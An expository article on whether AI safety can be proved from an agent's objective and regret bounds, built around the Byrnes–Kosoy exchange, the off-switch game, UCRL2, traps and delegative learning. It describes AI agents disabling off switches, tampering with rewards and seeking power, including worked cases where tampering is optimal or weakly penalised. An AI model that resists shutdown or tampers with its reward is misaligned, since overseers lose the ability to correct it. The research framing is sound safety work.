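# Can AI safety be proved from an agent's objective, without naming the ways it could fail?

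## What does it mean to prove safety from an objective?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, and one branch looks for mathematical proof that a system is safe. Engineers can test a system in many situations, but a capable system will meet situations that nobody tested, and some mistakes leave no chance to try again. A proof would cover every situation that satisfies its assumptions. Researchers who want such proofs disagree about what they should include.

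The usual example is the off-switch. Most goals are easier to reach for a machine that stays on, so a machine that plans well has some reason to stop people from turning it off. The implicit approach to ruling this out starts from the machine's objective, the function that scores its results. If tampering with the switch leads to bad scores, and someone proves that the machine's algorithm always scores close to the best possible, then the machine does not tamper. This follows without the proof having to include the switch. In the explicit approach, the researcher builds a mathematical model in which the machine can disable the switch or leave it alone, and proves that disabling it brings no advantage in that model.

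The clearest statement of the disagreement is Steven Byrnes's *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), an online post with Kosoy's replies inserted. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can learn and plan in every domain where people can.) Kosoy is an independent researcher who builds mathematical theories of intelligent agents, and her proofs are implicit. Byrnes, who works on the safety of algorithms resembling the human brain, doubts that such proofs will be available for the machines that matter.

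### A robot, a plan and a switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a model simple enough to work through by hand. A robot has a plan but does not know how much it is worth to a human. The robot can disable its off switch and carry out the plan, announce the plan and wait, or switch itself off, which counts as zero. If it waits, the human, who knows the plan's value, either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. The robot's score is whatever the human gets.

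Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the human always makes the right choice.

| What the robot does | Score if the plan is good | Score if the plan is bad | Average score | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the switch and acts | 10 | −20 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits for the human | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The robot is a minimal example of an *agent*. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy used that word for a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of its world, and uses them to make long-term plans. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does given what it has observed, so each row of the table is a policy. The *objective* is the function that assigns the scores. The *prior* is the set of hypotheses about the world that the agent starts with, together with the weight it gives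 each. Here, the robot has two hypotheses about the plan, with weights 0.8 and 0.2.

*Regret* is the gap between the score an agent gets and the score of the best policy it is compared with. In the table, the agent is compared with a robot that knew from the start whether the plan was good. That robot would score 10 if the plan was good and 0 if it was bad, or 8 on average, so disabling the switch has an average regret of 4.

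A *desideratum* is a precise condition that would make any algorithm meeting it safe. For this robot, the condition might be that average regret stays below 0.01. Disabling the switch adds an average of 4 to regret, so an algorithm that meets the condition can do it in at most one game in 400. A *guarantee* is a theorem that some algorithm meets the desideratum under stated assumptions. A theorem that puts an upper limit on regret is called a *regret bound*.

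This is a small example of the implicit argument. The bound could come from a general theorem about learning algorithms that applies to board games as well as switches. Nobody needs to consider the switch until afterwards, when they check the table to see how much disabling it lowers the objective's value.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue explicitly. They define the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone as the average score from waiting, minus the average score from the better of its two alternatives:

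$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Here $U$ is the plan's value and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets a plan of that value proceed. In the table, $\Delta$ is 8 − 4 = 4. Their theorem shows that, for every prior, $\Delta$ is never negative if the human chooses rationally, and it is strictly positive if the robot also gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. This is because a rational human's veto turns every negative value into zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

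Both arguments work only if disabling the switch scores worse than waiting. They differ in where someone has to think about the switch. Neither rules out disabling it when the plan is good, because the column for the good plan shows no loss in score for doing so. An argument from the score excludes tampering only to the extent that tampering risks a bad result, so an overseer who wants a working switch in every case needs something stronger. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) provides this by scoring the switch separately. The agent gets +1 for waiting and −1 for disabling the switch, however good the plan is, and this score is weighted so heavily that no gain elsewhere can make up for losing it.

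Two more terms concern the assumptions behind such proofs. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. If the plan is really worth −500, both of the robot's hypotheses are wrong and the averages in the table are meaningless. A *trap* is a state from which the agent can never return to good performance. If the robot plays every day and a bad plan burns down the laboratory, its regret grows every day afterward, whatever it does.

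The *intended output channel* is the route by which the agent can act on the world in the model, in this case the three moves in the table. A real robot might also exploit a bug in its operating system, which no row covers. According to Byrnes, Kosoy intends the desideratum and the guarantee to cover only the intended channel. For other routes, she has suggested running the algorithm under homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data that stays encrypted, though this would take an enormous amount of computing power. Byrnes sets those routes aside because he thinks the intended channel is the harder part of the problem.

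### The failures at issue

Byrnes remarks that hardly anyone outside the community that worries about catastrophic risk from AI discusses the known failure modes at issue in this dispute.

Power-seeking means gathering resources or influence because they help with almost any goal. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy's examples of things that help in this way are survival, more resources and greater intelligence. An agent that tampers with its off switch is trying to survive. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, in a line Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets its overseers correct it or shut it down.

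In reward tampering, often called wireheading, the agent alters whatever computes or delivers its reward instead of doing the task. Nayebi models this as a single action that sets all later rewards to more than twice the maximum the task could give.

A trained system may also come to pursue a goal that differs from its training objective. Byrnes compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving more descendants but produced people who use contraceptives. *Inner alignment* means that the system's goal matches its training objective.

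Finally, a goal can lose its meaning when the agent's picture of the world changes. For example, an agent might have a goal about solid objects and then learn a physics in which there are only fields. This is usually called an ontological crisis, a name Kosoy dislikes because she thinks it presupposes a particular framing. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) addresses a related question, which she calls value ontology: how an agent can have goals about things it never directly observes, such as the number of people with malaria.

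### The 2021 exchange

Byrnes, who marks his confidence in the post as low, expects that anyone who builds a safe AGI will have to discuss wireheading, ontological crises and other such problems by name and find a specific solution to each. Kosoy seemed to work as if this were unnecessary, so Byrnes asked whether he was wasting his time on the wrong things. Kosoy replied that she doesn't think she disagrees with him.

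Byrnes first tries to explain the difference by where researchers start. Some take an algorithm that might scale up to AGI and try to make it safe. Byrnes includes himself in this group, with the human brain as his algorithm, along with everyone who works on the safety of present-day neural networks. Kosoy starts with a condition that would make a system safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet it. One of her conditions, the Hippocratic principle, is that an AI should not make things worse, judged by the user's own beliefs, than they would be if the user handled them alone.

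Byrnes then withdraws most of this contrast. Somebody who starts from an algorithm and proves that it has a desirable property can call that property a desideratum. Somebody who starts from desiderata will already have particular algorithms and failures in mind, because they need a condition strong enough to ensure safety but weak enough for some algorithm to satisfy. Both could arrive at the same theorem. Both sides also think proof is worth having, since Byrnes would like theorems too.

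He thinks they differ in the content of the finished proof. A proof of the sort he expects would contain many pages defining the failure modes, generalising them and showing that the algorithm is immune, whereas they would barely come up in a proof of Kosoy's sort. His test case is the implicit off-switch argument. He says it feels as though "corrigibility got magically pulled out of a hat", but admits that he cannot point to a particular flaw.

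Byrnes supports his hunch by arguing that a learner capable enough to matter would probably have goals of its own, and that nobody could prove it scores well before dealing with those goals. Kosoy answers the charge of sleight of hand with a comparison to cryptography, where a proof can cover attacks that nobody has listed.

Near the end, Byrnes offers another explanation for the disagreement. He suggests that Kosoy has in mind a particular class of algorithms, which adjust the weights on a list of hypotheses and are too simple to contain any goals that could go wrong. Kosoy flatly rejects this, writing that she is thinking about a class of desiderata and makes no strong claim about what the algorithms do inside. On Byrnes's account, then, they disagree about which machines engineers will build, but Kosoy's reply suggests that they disagree about what anyone can prove about a machine, however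 it works.

### Three claims that sound alike

The table's scores are the same whichever row the robot follows, so the objective alone does not determine whether the switch survives. A good enough objective therefore does not make every algorithm safe, and Kosoy does not claim that it does.

Even a perfect optimiser of the right objective can tamper with its off-switch. Suppose the robot is certain that its plan is worth 10 and thinks the human wrongly presses the switch one time in ten. It then values waiting at 9 and disabling the switch at 10, so it disables the switch. If it was wrong about the plan, the human gets −20. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three premises for the robot in such games, only one of which is the objective: the robot aims only to satisfy human preferences, it is at first uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source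 of information about them. The robot's certainty in this example may not be unusual, since *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures, explicitly without claiming a theorem, that agents normally treat their goal as settled.

A further difficulty is that a trained model may not satisfy its objective. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) dispute the common assumption that it will. They argue that errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation guarantee systematic deviations, however well the developer specified the objective. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, also warns that a model can do well on its training measure and still act unsafely in a different setting.

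Kosoy claims that the objective *together with a proven bound on performance* can establish safety. The argument of Maier and colleagues does not refute this, because a regret bound limits how far the system falls short of its objective. Their argument does show that the bound is essential, and few bounds exist for today's neural networks. Kosoy concedes in her replies to Byrnes that little can be proved about deep learning while people understand it so poorly. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she also writes that a proof gives no absolute confidence and reduces the problem to becoming confident in the assumptions of the model.

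The robot that is certain its plan is good shows how much a safety proof depends on those assumptions. Disabling the off switch has zero expected regret under the robot's own prior, so a regret bound averaged over that prior would certify the tampering. If the plan is in fact bad, the realizability assumption has failed, because the prior gave no probability to the plan being bad.

Nayebi considers a class of models that contain a shutdown action, a reward-tampering action and some catastrophic states. He proves that no single reward function can meet all five of his conditions for corrigibility, which he takes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, across the whole class. His premises include that the catastrophic states earn positive reward and that tampering earns more than honest work. The implicit argument assumes instead that failures score badly, so the theorem is better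 read as a warning about how much depends on the choice of objective than as a refutation of Kosoy's claim.

Byrnes concedes more than the tone of his post suggests. He works through an algorithm that Kosoy designed to satisfy the Hippocratic principle. The algorithm's learner predicts what the user will do and how the user will later judge it. Byrnes says that if those predictions are accurate enough, the system is safe as far as he can tell, provided that encryption deals with the unintended channels. He doubts whether anyone can prove that the predictions are that accurate.

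Kosoy also argues that failure modes may guide the design of a theory without appearing in its proofs. She tells Byrnes that she finds them useful for checking whether her models capture everything they should. She often asks how an approach would deal with a particular failure, to see whether she has "inadvertently assumed the problem away somewhere". A few failure modes do appear in her mathematics in another form. When Byrnes says that her picture doesn't include inner misalignment, she answers that it does, as the possibility of malign hypotheses in the prior.

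Byrnes's view is roughly that a proven bound would settle safety, but he rejects this claim about method because he thinks that proving the bound for a capable learner would require working through the failure modes one by one. The two kinds of work can still belong to the same research programme. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), Skalse asks for regret bounds that depend on how far apart two reward functions are and, in the same list of questions, asks which distinct failure modes researchers could identify and characterise.

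## How does a bound on performance become a bound on harm?

In the off-switch game, the robot acts only once, so dividing its regret by the loss from tampering gives a limit on how often it tampers. Most agents act many times. Such an agent might disable its switch early and then work well enough to keep its total score high, so we could infer little about the switch from a bound on the total. The implicit argument therefore needs a way to assign regret to individual actions that later good work cannot offset.

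### Charging regret to single actions

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has a standard result that meets both needs, the performance difference lemma. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits it to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, prove it for a task of $H$ moves in which the agent sees the state of its world before each move. When the comparison is with the best possible policy, the lemma becomes

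$$V^{*}-V^{\pi}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[V^{*}_h(s_h)-Q^{*}_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The left side is the agent's regret: the best policy's expected score $V^*$ minus the agent's expected score $V^\pi$. On the right, $s_h$ is the state before move $h$ and $a_h$ is the agent's action there. $V^*_h(s_h)$ is the highest expected score still available from that state, and $Q^*_h(s_h,a_h)$ is the highest still available once the agent has taken that action. The symbol $\mathbb{E}^\pi$ means an average over the agent's own runs of the task. Each term is the expected score the agent loses by taking one action, even if it plays perfectly afterwards.

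To see why this holds, imagine that the agent plays the first few moves and a perfect player then takes over. The expected score is $V^*$ if the perfect player makes every move and $V^\pi$ if the agent does. Giving the agent one more move lowers the expected score by exactly the loss on that move, so the losses add up to $V^* - V^\pi$.

None of these losses can be negative, because no action leads to anything better than the best continuation. An agent that has lost points by tampering therefore can't win them back. Suppose that tampering always loses at least $c$, in whatever state the agent does it, and that total regret is at most $e$. Every run that includes tampering adds at least $c$ to the total, so if $p$ is the probability that the agent ever tampers during a run,

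$$p\,c\le e,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad p\le \frac{e}{c}.$$

This step works only if the agent is compared with the best policy. Kosoy's Hippocratic principle compares it with a human user, which allows some of the terms to be negative. If the agent's ordinary work beats the human's by 0.3 and tampering lowers its performance by 0.5, the agent could tamper in 60% of its runs and still match the human on average.

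### What the numbers look like

If scores are scaled so that the best attainable value is 1, and tampering lowers the score by at least 0.5, a regret bound of 0.01 limits the probability of tampering to 2%. The true probability may be lower, because harmless mistakes also add to regret. An agent might tamper in 1% of runs, losing 0.5 each time, and botch some harmless part of the job in 2.5% of runs, losing 0.2 each time. Each kind of failure adds 0.005 to its regret. Someone who knows only the total can't rule out that all of it comes from tampering.

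In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes praises Kosoy's approach because it can prove safety for an imperfect system, such as one whose regret is at most 0.01. Whether 0.01 is small enough depends on $c$ and on how bad the harm is. A 2% chance of a catastrophe is far too high, and $e$ must be at most 0.0000005 to reduce it to one in a million.

Learning algorithms reach low regret only with experience. In many theorems, the average regret after $T$ steps falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Suppose that it is exactly $1/\sqrt{T}$, that each step is a complete run of the task, and that tampering still adds 0.5 to a run's regret.

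| Highest acceptable chance of tampering per run | Average regret needed | Steps needed | Runs with tampering that the bound permits along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 | 4 million | 4,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0000005 | 4 trillion | 4 million |

The last column follows from the total regret, which is $\sqrt{T}$ and keeps growing while the average regret falls. A stricter target for average regret permits more tampering in total, because the agent spends longer learning. Byrnes gives a deliberately silly example where the objective is "don't kill anyone". He writes that a guarantee of a good score on it is a guarantee that the AI "won't kill too many people".

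The inequality suits the implicit approach because its derivation does not depend on what tampering is. The same limit applies collectively to all actions that lose at least $c$, including those nobody has thought of.

### Where the inference breaks down

Some harms lower the objective only slightly. Suppose a delivery robot is scored only on prompt deliveries, and disabling its switch delays one delivery slightly, for a loss of $c = 0.001$. If $e = 0.01$, the limit $e/c$ on the probability of tampering is 10. No probability exceeds 1, so the robot could tamper on every run without violating its bound.

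A harm can also register as only a small loss, because the lemma counts only what perfect play after the action could not recover. If an agent disables its switch for an hour and then repairs it, its overseers have no control during that hour, but the loss is close to zero under an objective that scores only the work.

Tampering may be the best policy under the objective, and then the same inequality puts a lower bound on how often the agent tampers. Suppose that leaving the switch alone scores 0.5 less than tampering. An agent with regret of at most 0.01 then leaves it alone in at most 2% of runs and tampers in at least 98%. Improving the algorithm makes this worse, because lower regret requires more tampering. Only changing the objective, or what the agent believes about its overseers, can help.

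The inference can fail even with a good objective if the bound holds only on average over the agent's prior. Suppose the prior gives weight 0.99 to worlds where the agent performs perfectly and 0.01 to a world where it always tampers and scores nothing. Its average regret is 0.01, but if it is in the world where it tampers, it does so every time, even though realizability holds.

### Guarantees on average and guarantees in every world

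A *Bayesian* guarantee limits average regret over a prior, whereas a *frequentist* guarantee limits regret in each possible world separately. If $w_i$ is the prior weight of world $i$ and $R_i$ is the agent's regret there, the two conditions are

$$\text{Bayesian: }\ \sum_i w_i R_i\le e\qquad\qquad \text{frequentist: }\ R_i\le e\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Since no $R_i$ is negative, a Bayesian guarantee of $e$ implies that regret in a world of weight $w$ is at most $e/w$, so the limit on tampering there is $e/(wc)$. For a world with a weight of one in a thousand, the limit is a thousand times looser. If regret falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, the agent needs a million times as many steps to restore the original limit, which raises the 4 trillion steps in the table to 4 million trillion.

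A prior broad enough for the real world would have much smaller weights than that. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every environment a computer program could generate and favours the simpler ones. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description roughly halves its weight, so an environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about $10^{-30}$. AIXI achieves the best possible average score by definition, but Kosoy points out that this doesn't make it optimal in any particular environment. She lists the lack of frequentist guarantees as one of the key problems for a theory of agents.

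Her main reason rests on her proposal that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. Learning which hypothesis is true then means coming to behave optimally in the world where that hypothesis is true, and a guarantee that this will happen is a frequentist guarantee. Such a guarantee also shows how much data the learning takes. Anyone who plans to have an AI learn human values needs to know this, because the AI must have enough information to learn them in a practical amount of time.

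She also argues that people only ever observe one universe, so a good average over many imaginary universes gives no obvious reason to expect good results in this one. Her last argument is that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet humans can design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some underlying frequentist guarantee. This argument is weaker than the other two, because a species can do well in many unfamiliar environments without doing well in all of them.

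In a 2021 reply to Byrnes, she described a weaker requirement, a Bayesian regret bound, as a useful desideratum for the algorithms that might become AGI. A footnote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* likewise notes that researchers sometimes accept guarantees that fail only in a set of worlds with prior probability zero. With unlimited time, the weaker and stronger requirements are nearly equivalent, because if average regret shrinks towards zero, so does $e/w$ for every world with a positive weight. But $e/w$ can take longer than average regret to become small, and an agent can do harm in the meantime.

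### A standard bound for a small world

For small worlds, frequentist bounds are well developed. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, prove one for Markov decision processes, which are worlds where the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. Their algorithm, UCRL2, starts out knowing only which states and actions exist. It works out which decision processes are plausible given its data so far, picks the one that offers the highest average reward, and follows a nearly optimal policy for that process. Once it has doubled its experience of some action in some state, it recalculates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its total regret after $T$ steps satisfies

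$$\Delta(T)\le 34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}$$

Each step is a single action with a reward between 0 and 1. The regret $\Delta(T)$ is $T$ times the best achievable long-run reward per step, minus the total reward the agent collects in $T$ steps. There are $S$ states and $A$ actions. The diameter $D$ is the expected number of steps the quickest route takes between the two states that are furthest apart. The designer chooses $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the bound fails.

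The theorem covers every decision process with a finite diameter, but its constants are large. In a tiny world with 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 20, with $\delta$ set to 0.01, the bound exceeds the maximum possible regret for roughly the first 13 billion steps. Jaksch and colleagues also give a formula for the number of steps needed to guarantee a chosen average regret. For an average of 0.01 per step in this world, that number is about 380 trillion. Raising the confidence by reducing $\delta$ to one in 10 million adds less than 60% to the number of steps, while reducing the average regret tenfold multiplies it by more than 100.

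The guarantee may require so many steps largely because of the method of proof. Jaksch and colleagues show that for any algorithm there is a world of the same size and diameter in which expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. In the example, that rules out a guaranteed average regret of 0.01 after 4,000 steps, far fewer than 380 trillion. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) narrowed the gap with an algorithm whose regret grows as $\sqrt{DSAT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

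Similarly good bounds exist for tasks that restart after a fixed number of moves. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) report in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* that the best algorithms for such tasks match the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors. They also improve the constants for UCBVI, an older algorithm, and find that this significantly improves its performance in experiments.

Average regret can also fall much faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. Jaksch and colleagues prove that UCRL2's expected total regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$ when there is a clear gap between the average reward of the best policy and that of the next best. If average regret were exactly $\log(T)/T$, the one-in-a-million target would take about 35 million steps instead of 4 trillion. However, the best and next best policies may both be harmless. If they score almost equally well, the gap is tiny and the bound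 is weak, even if tampering would greatly reduce reward.

A finite diameter also means that the agent can get from any state back to any other, so a single mistake reduces its total reward by at most about $D$. UCRL2's regret bound is always many times larger than $D$, so it can limit how often the algorithm tampers but can never rule out a first attempt. Optimism makes that attempt more likely, because UCRL2 assumes that a rarely tried action is as good as its data allow. Guarantees against irreversible mistakes need other assumptions, such as a mentor whom the agent can ask for help, as in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

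The hardest quantity to keep small is $S$, the number of states. A world of 100 two-state objects has about $10^{30}$ states. Kosoy concludes that any realistic algorithm must exploit some structure in its environment. She would like regret to depend on the amount of information needed to describe the world, which may be very small even when $S$ is enormous.

### The password game

Kosoy shows with a simple example that, in worlds with changing states, no satisfactory regret bound can depend only on the length of the world's description, its diameter and the time available. Such a bound would naturally extend a result by Russo and Van Roy, which Kosoy cites, on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly from the same options and its choices don't change the world. They found that regret in these problems grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, which measures how much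 information the agent has to learn.

An agent uses a terminal with two keys, 0 and 1, and has to enter a password of $n$ bits. The state of the world is the string it has typed so far. If the completed string is correct, the agent reaches a state with a reward of 1 per step, where it can stay indefinitely. If the string is wrong, the terminal clears and the agent starts again. Every other state has a reward of 0.

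Describing this world takes a few lines of rules plus the $n$ bits of the password. Its diameter is less than $2n$, since the agent can always finish a wrong string and type a new one. But the agent can only guess the password, which takes about half of the $2^n$ possible attempts on average. For a 40-bit password, that is roughly 550 billion attempts, even though the agent can get from any state to any other in fewer than 80 keystrokes. Until it succeeds, the agent earns nothing, while an agent that knew the password would earn 1 on almost every step. Regret therefore grows in proportion to time for an exponentially long period. A bound built from fixed powers of $n$ and $T$ raised to a power below 1 cannot hold once $n$ is large.

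The password game doesn't contradict the theorem for UCRL2, because the game has $2^n$ states and the theorem's bound grows with the number of states, $S$. Kosoy's *Entropic Regret I* derives a bound for a simplified setting from the prior's entropy and a measure of dimension. In the password game the entropy is only $n$ bits, so some other part of any such bound has to account for the exponential delay.

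The password is slow to learn because a failed attempt at the terminal eliminates only one string and gives no partial feedback. Foster and Rakhlin describe a similar puzzle, the combination lock, that does give partial feedback. The agent must choose correctly between two actions $H$ times in a row, but it sees at once when it has made a wrong choice. With $H = 20$, an agent that acts at random needs about a million attempts. An agent that remembers where it went wrong fails at most 20 times, because each failure reveals one correct choice.

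The game also shows a weakness in using regret to measure harm. An agent that types one password after another has an average regret close to 1 because it does not know the right one, so $e/c$ is no use as a limit on tampering, even if the agent never tampers. One remedy is to compare the agent with a rival that knows the rules of the game but not the password. This removes the unavoidable regret, and what remains could be small enough to exclude tampering. However, the resulting guarantee is an average over passwords, so the agent might still tamper for a few of them.

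## Can performance be bounded when some mistakes cannot be undone?

In the password game, a wrong guess only wastes time, because the terminal clears and the agent can try again. If the agent falls into a trap, it cannot try again. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two tiny worlds to show that a good regret bound may be impossible when traps exist.

An agent could be in either of two worlds. In the first, it earns 1 on every step as long as it takes action $a$, but if it ever takes action $b$, it earns 0 forever after. The second world is the same with $a$ and $b$ swapped. Before its first move, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. Whichever action it takes first, it loses all the achievable reward in one of the worlds. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it loses half the achievable reward on average in both. Every algorithm therefore has regret that grows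 in proportion to time in at least one of the worlds.

Asking only for a good average score over the prior doesn't help much. If the agent gives each world a weight of one half, both opening moves have the same expected score, so either is optimal given what the agent knows, but half of all runs still end in the trap. Kosoy also notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that when the hypotheses may contain traps, even approximating the policy with the best average score is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast general method to exist. This is true even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

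Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that no mistake is permanent. They need some such assumption because a learner usually finds the best actions by trying all of them repeatedly. UCRL2's bound assumes that the world has a finite diameter, which means the learner can get from any state to any other and so can always recover. Other theorems divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or ignore lasting damage from earlier episodes when they calculate regret. Kosoy points out that if the calculation ignores lasting damage, an agent can fall into a trap and still have low regret. Algorithms designed to do well by this measure in a broad enough range of worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not in surgery or spacecraft control.

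Traps are especially hard to avoid when the world contains other agents, because they have memories. If nobody can erase those memories, the agent can never fully undo what it has done to those agents.

### Learning from what a human avoids

The agent in the two worlds needs information from somewhere else. Kosoy notes that what its designers know about danger is often complex and partly intuitive, which makes it hard to write down in full, so she lets the agent watch a person instead. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to a human advisor, who chooses from the same set of actions. The agent sees the advisor's choice and its result. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes gives the example of a human and an AI that can press the same keys on a keyboard. A person and a robot cooking together would not fit the model, because moving a human arm and moving a robot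 arm are different actions, and the person and the robot work at the same time.

Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that reduces the long-run reward still available, and so never enters a trap. Kosoy also assumes that, in every state, the advisor has a probability greater than $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. An advisor can meet both conditions and still perform poorly. In a world without traps, even an advisor who acts at random can meet them, so an agent that always delegated to the advisor might never do well.

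The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the advisor's habits. Kosoy assumes that one of them is true (realizability). At the start of each episode of $T$ steps, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for it. If any hypothesis it still considers gives the advisor zero probability of taking the policy's next action in the current state, the agent delegates to the advisor instead of acting. It updates its beliefs after every step and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

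In the two-world example, the agent only has to delegate once. Suppose $a$ is the safe action and the agent plans to take it. The agent delegates because the advisor would never take $a$ in the other world. The advisor then takes $a$, which rules out that world, so the agent takes $a$ from then on. Neither of them falls into the trap, and nobody has to describe it to the agent.

Kosoy's theorem limits the agent's regret, averaged over the $N$ hypotheses:

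$$\text{average regret}\le C\left(\eta N+\frac{\bar t}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{h\,\eta}}+\Big(|A|+\frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big)\frac{T\ln N}{h\,\eta^{2}}\right)$$

Regret here runs from 0 to 1. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes each step's reward count for slightly less than the previous step's, and the horizon $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. There are $|A|$ actions, $\bar t$ measures the possible loss from a recoverable mistake, and $C$ is a constant Kosoy does not specify.

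The term $\eta N$ accounts for the chance that the agent drops the true hypothesis. Until that happens, the agent takes only actions that the real advisor might take. The advisor never enters a trap, so the agent doesn't either, and all its mistakes are recoverable. The term $\bar t/T$ accounts for the lasting loss from these mistakes.

The square-root term covers episodes in which the agent follows the wrong hypothesis. The agent loses nothing in these episodes unless its rewards differ from those it would get by following the right one, and any difference gives it evidence about which hypothesis is right.

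The last term covers delegation, which lowers performance because the advisor often chooses badly. The agent delegates only when it is uncertain about what she might do, so watching her gives it information. This step of the proof requires her to take the best action with probability greater than $\epsilon$, because if she took it very rarely, the agent could watch for a long time without learning whether she ever would. The agent can gain at most $\ln N$ of information in total, so the expected number of delegations is at most roughly $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$.

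By choosing $\eta$ and $T$ to balance these terms, Kosoy obtains a frequentist bound for each hypothesis:

$$\text{regret}\le C\left(\frac{N^{6}\ln N\,(\bar t+1)\,\big(|A|+\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)}{h}\right)^{1/4}$$

Because of the fourth root, this guarantee improves slowly as the horizon grows. Suppose there are 10 hypotheses and 10 actions, with $\epsilon=0.1$, $\bar t=9$ and $C=1$. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01, the agent needs a horizon of about 46 quadrillion steps, and a tenfold lower regret requires a horizon 10,000 times as long. With a probability of at least 98%, though, the agent delegates no more than about 820 million times, or on average once every 56 million steps. The designer has to choose the horizon in advance, because $\eta$ and $T$ depend on it.

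The delegation rule prevents some failures that the objective misses. The delivery robot's score hardly changes when it disables its switch, but under Kosoy's rule it would leave the switch alone if the advisor would never disable it and the robot has not ruled out the true hypothesis.

This argument is weak because it assumes that the advisor would never take a disastrous action. If there is even one chance in a million that the advisor would take one, the true hypothesis gives that action a positive probability and no longer makes the agent delegate. If the other hypotheses also give the action a positive probability, and the agent is following one that wrongly rates it as best, the agent takes it. Byrnes gives the example of a human who plays Russian roulette once and survives. The AI should not conclude from this that it can sign her up for more rounds.

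### Doing no worse than the human

Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, which she proposed in March 2021, allows for a human who makes fatal mistakes. It requires only that the AI do no worse than she would on her own. Suppose that $w_i$ is the weight the AI's prior gives to world $i$. Let $U_i(T)$ be the expected value of the situation at time $T$ in that world, as the user judges it, if she works alone, and let $A_i(T)$ be the expected value if the AI is in control. The condition is

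$$\sum_i w_i\,\max\{0,\;U_i(T)-A_i(T)\}\le e\qquad\text{for every }T.$$

The maximum prevents the AI from making up for a loss in one possible world with a gain in another. Because the condition covers every $T$, the AI also can't make up for a loss now with gains later. Within a single world, however, good outcomes can still offset bad ones. And since the condition is an average over the prior, a world with a small weight can have a large shortfall.

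An AI that always delegates satisfies the principle but doesn't help the human. Kosoy's example of a more useful design is Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. The human works on a task and keeps reporting how likely she is to succeed or fail, and how soon, if she continues alone. In Byrnes's illustration, she might report a 0.01% chance of success in the next hour, a 0.01% chance of failure and a 99.98% chance of still being at work. The AI learns to predict what she will do and how her reports will change as a result. It can't choose whatever makes her reports most optimistic, because a few drinks might make her more hopeful but less likely to succeed.

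It uses a variant of *quantilization*, a weaker form of optimisation in which an agent chooses among options drawn from a trusted source. The AI samples five plans for the next hour from its prediction of the human's behaviour, then carries out the one it expects to leave her most optimistic. Suppose she correctly puts her chance of disaster in that hour at no more than 1%. The chance that at least one of the five plans is disastrous is then at most $1-0.99^5$, or 4.9%. The AI's risk is that high only if it always mistakes a disastrous plan for the best one.

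| Plans sampled | Highest chance of disaster in the hour | Average rank of the best plan among the human's own | Improvement needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50th percentile | None |
| 5 | 4.9% | 83rd percentile | 4.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 95th percentile | 21% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99th percentile | 170% |

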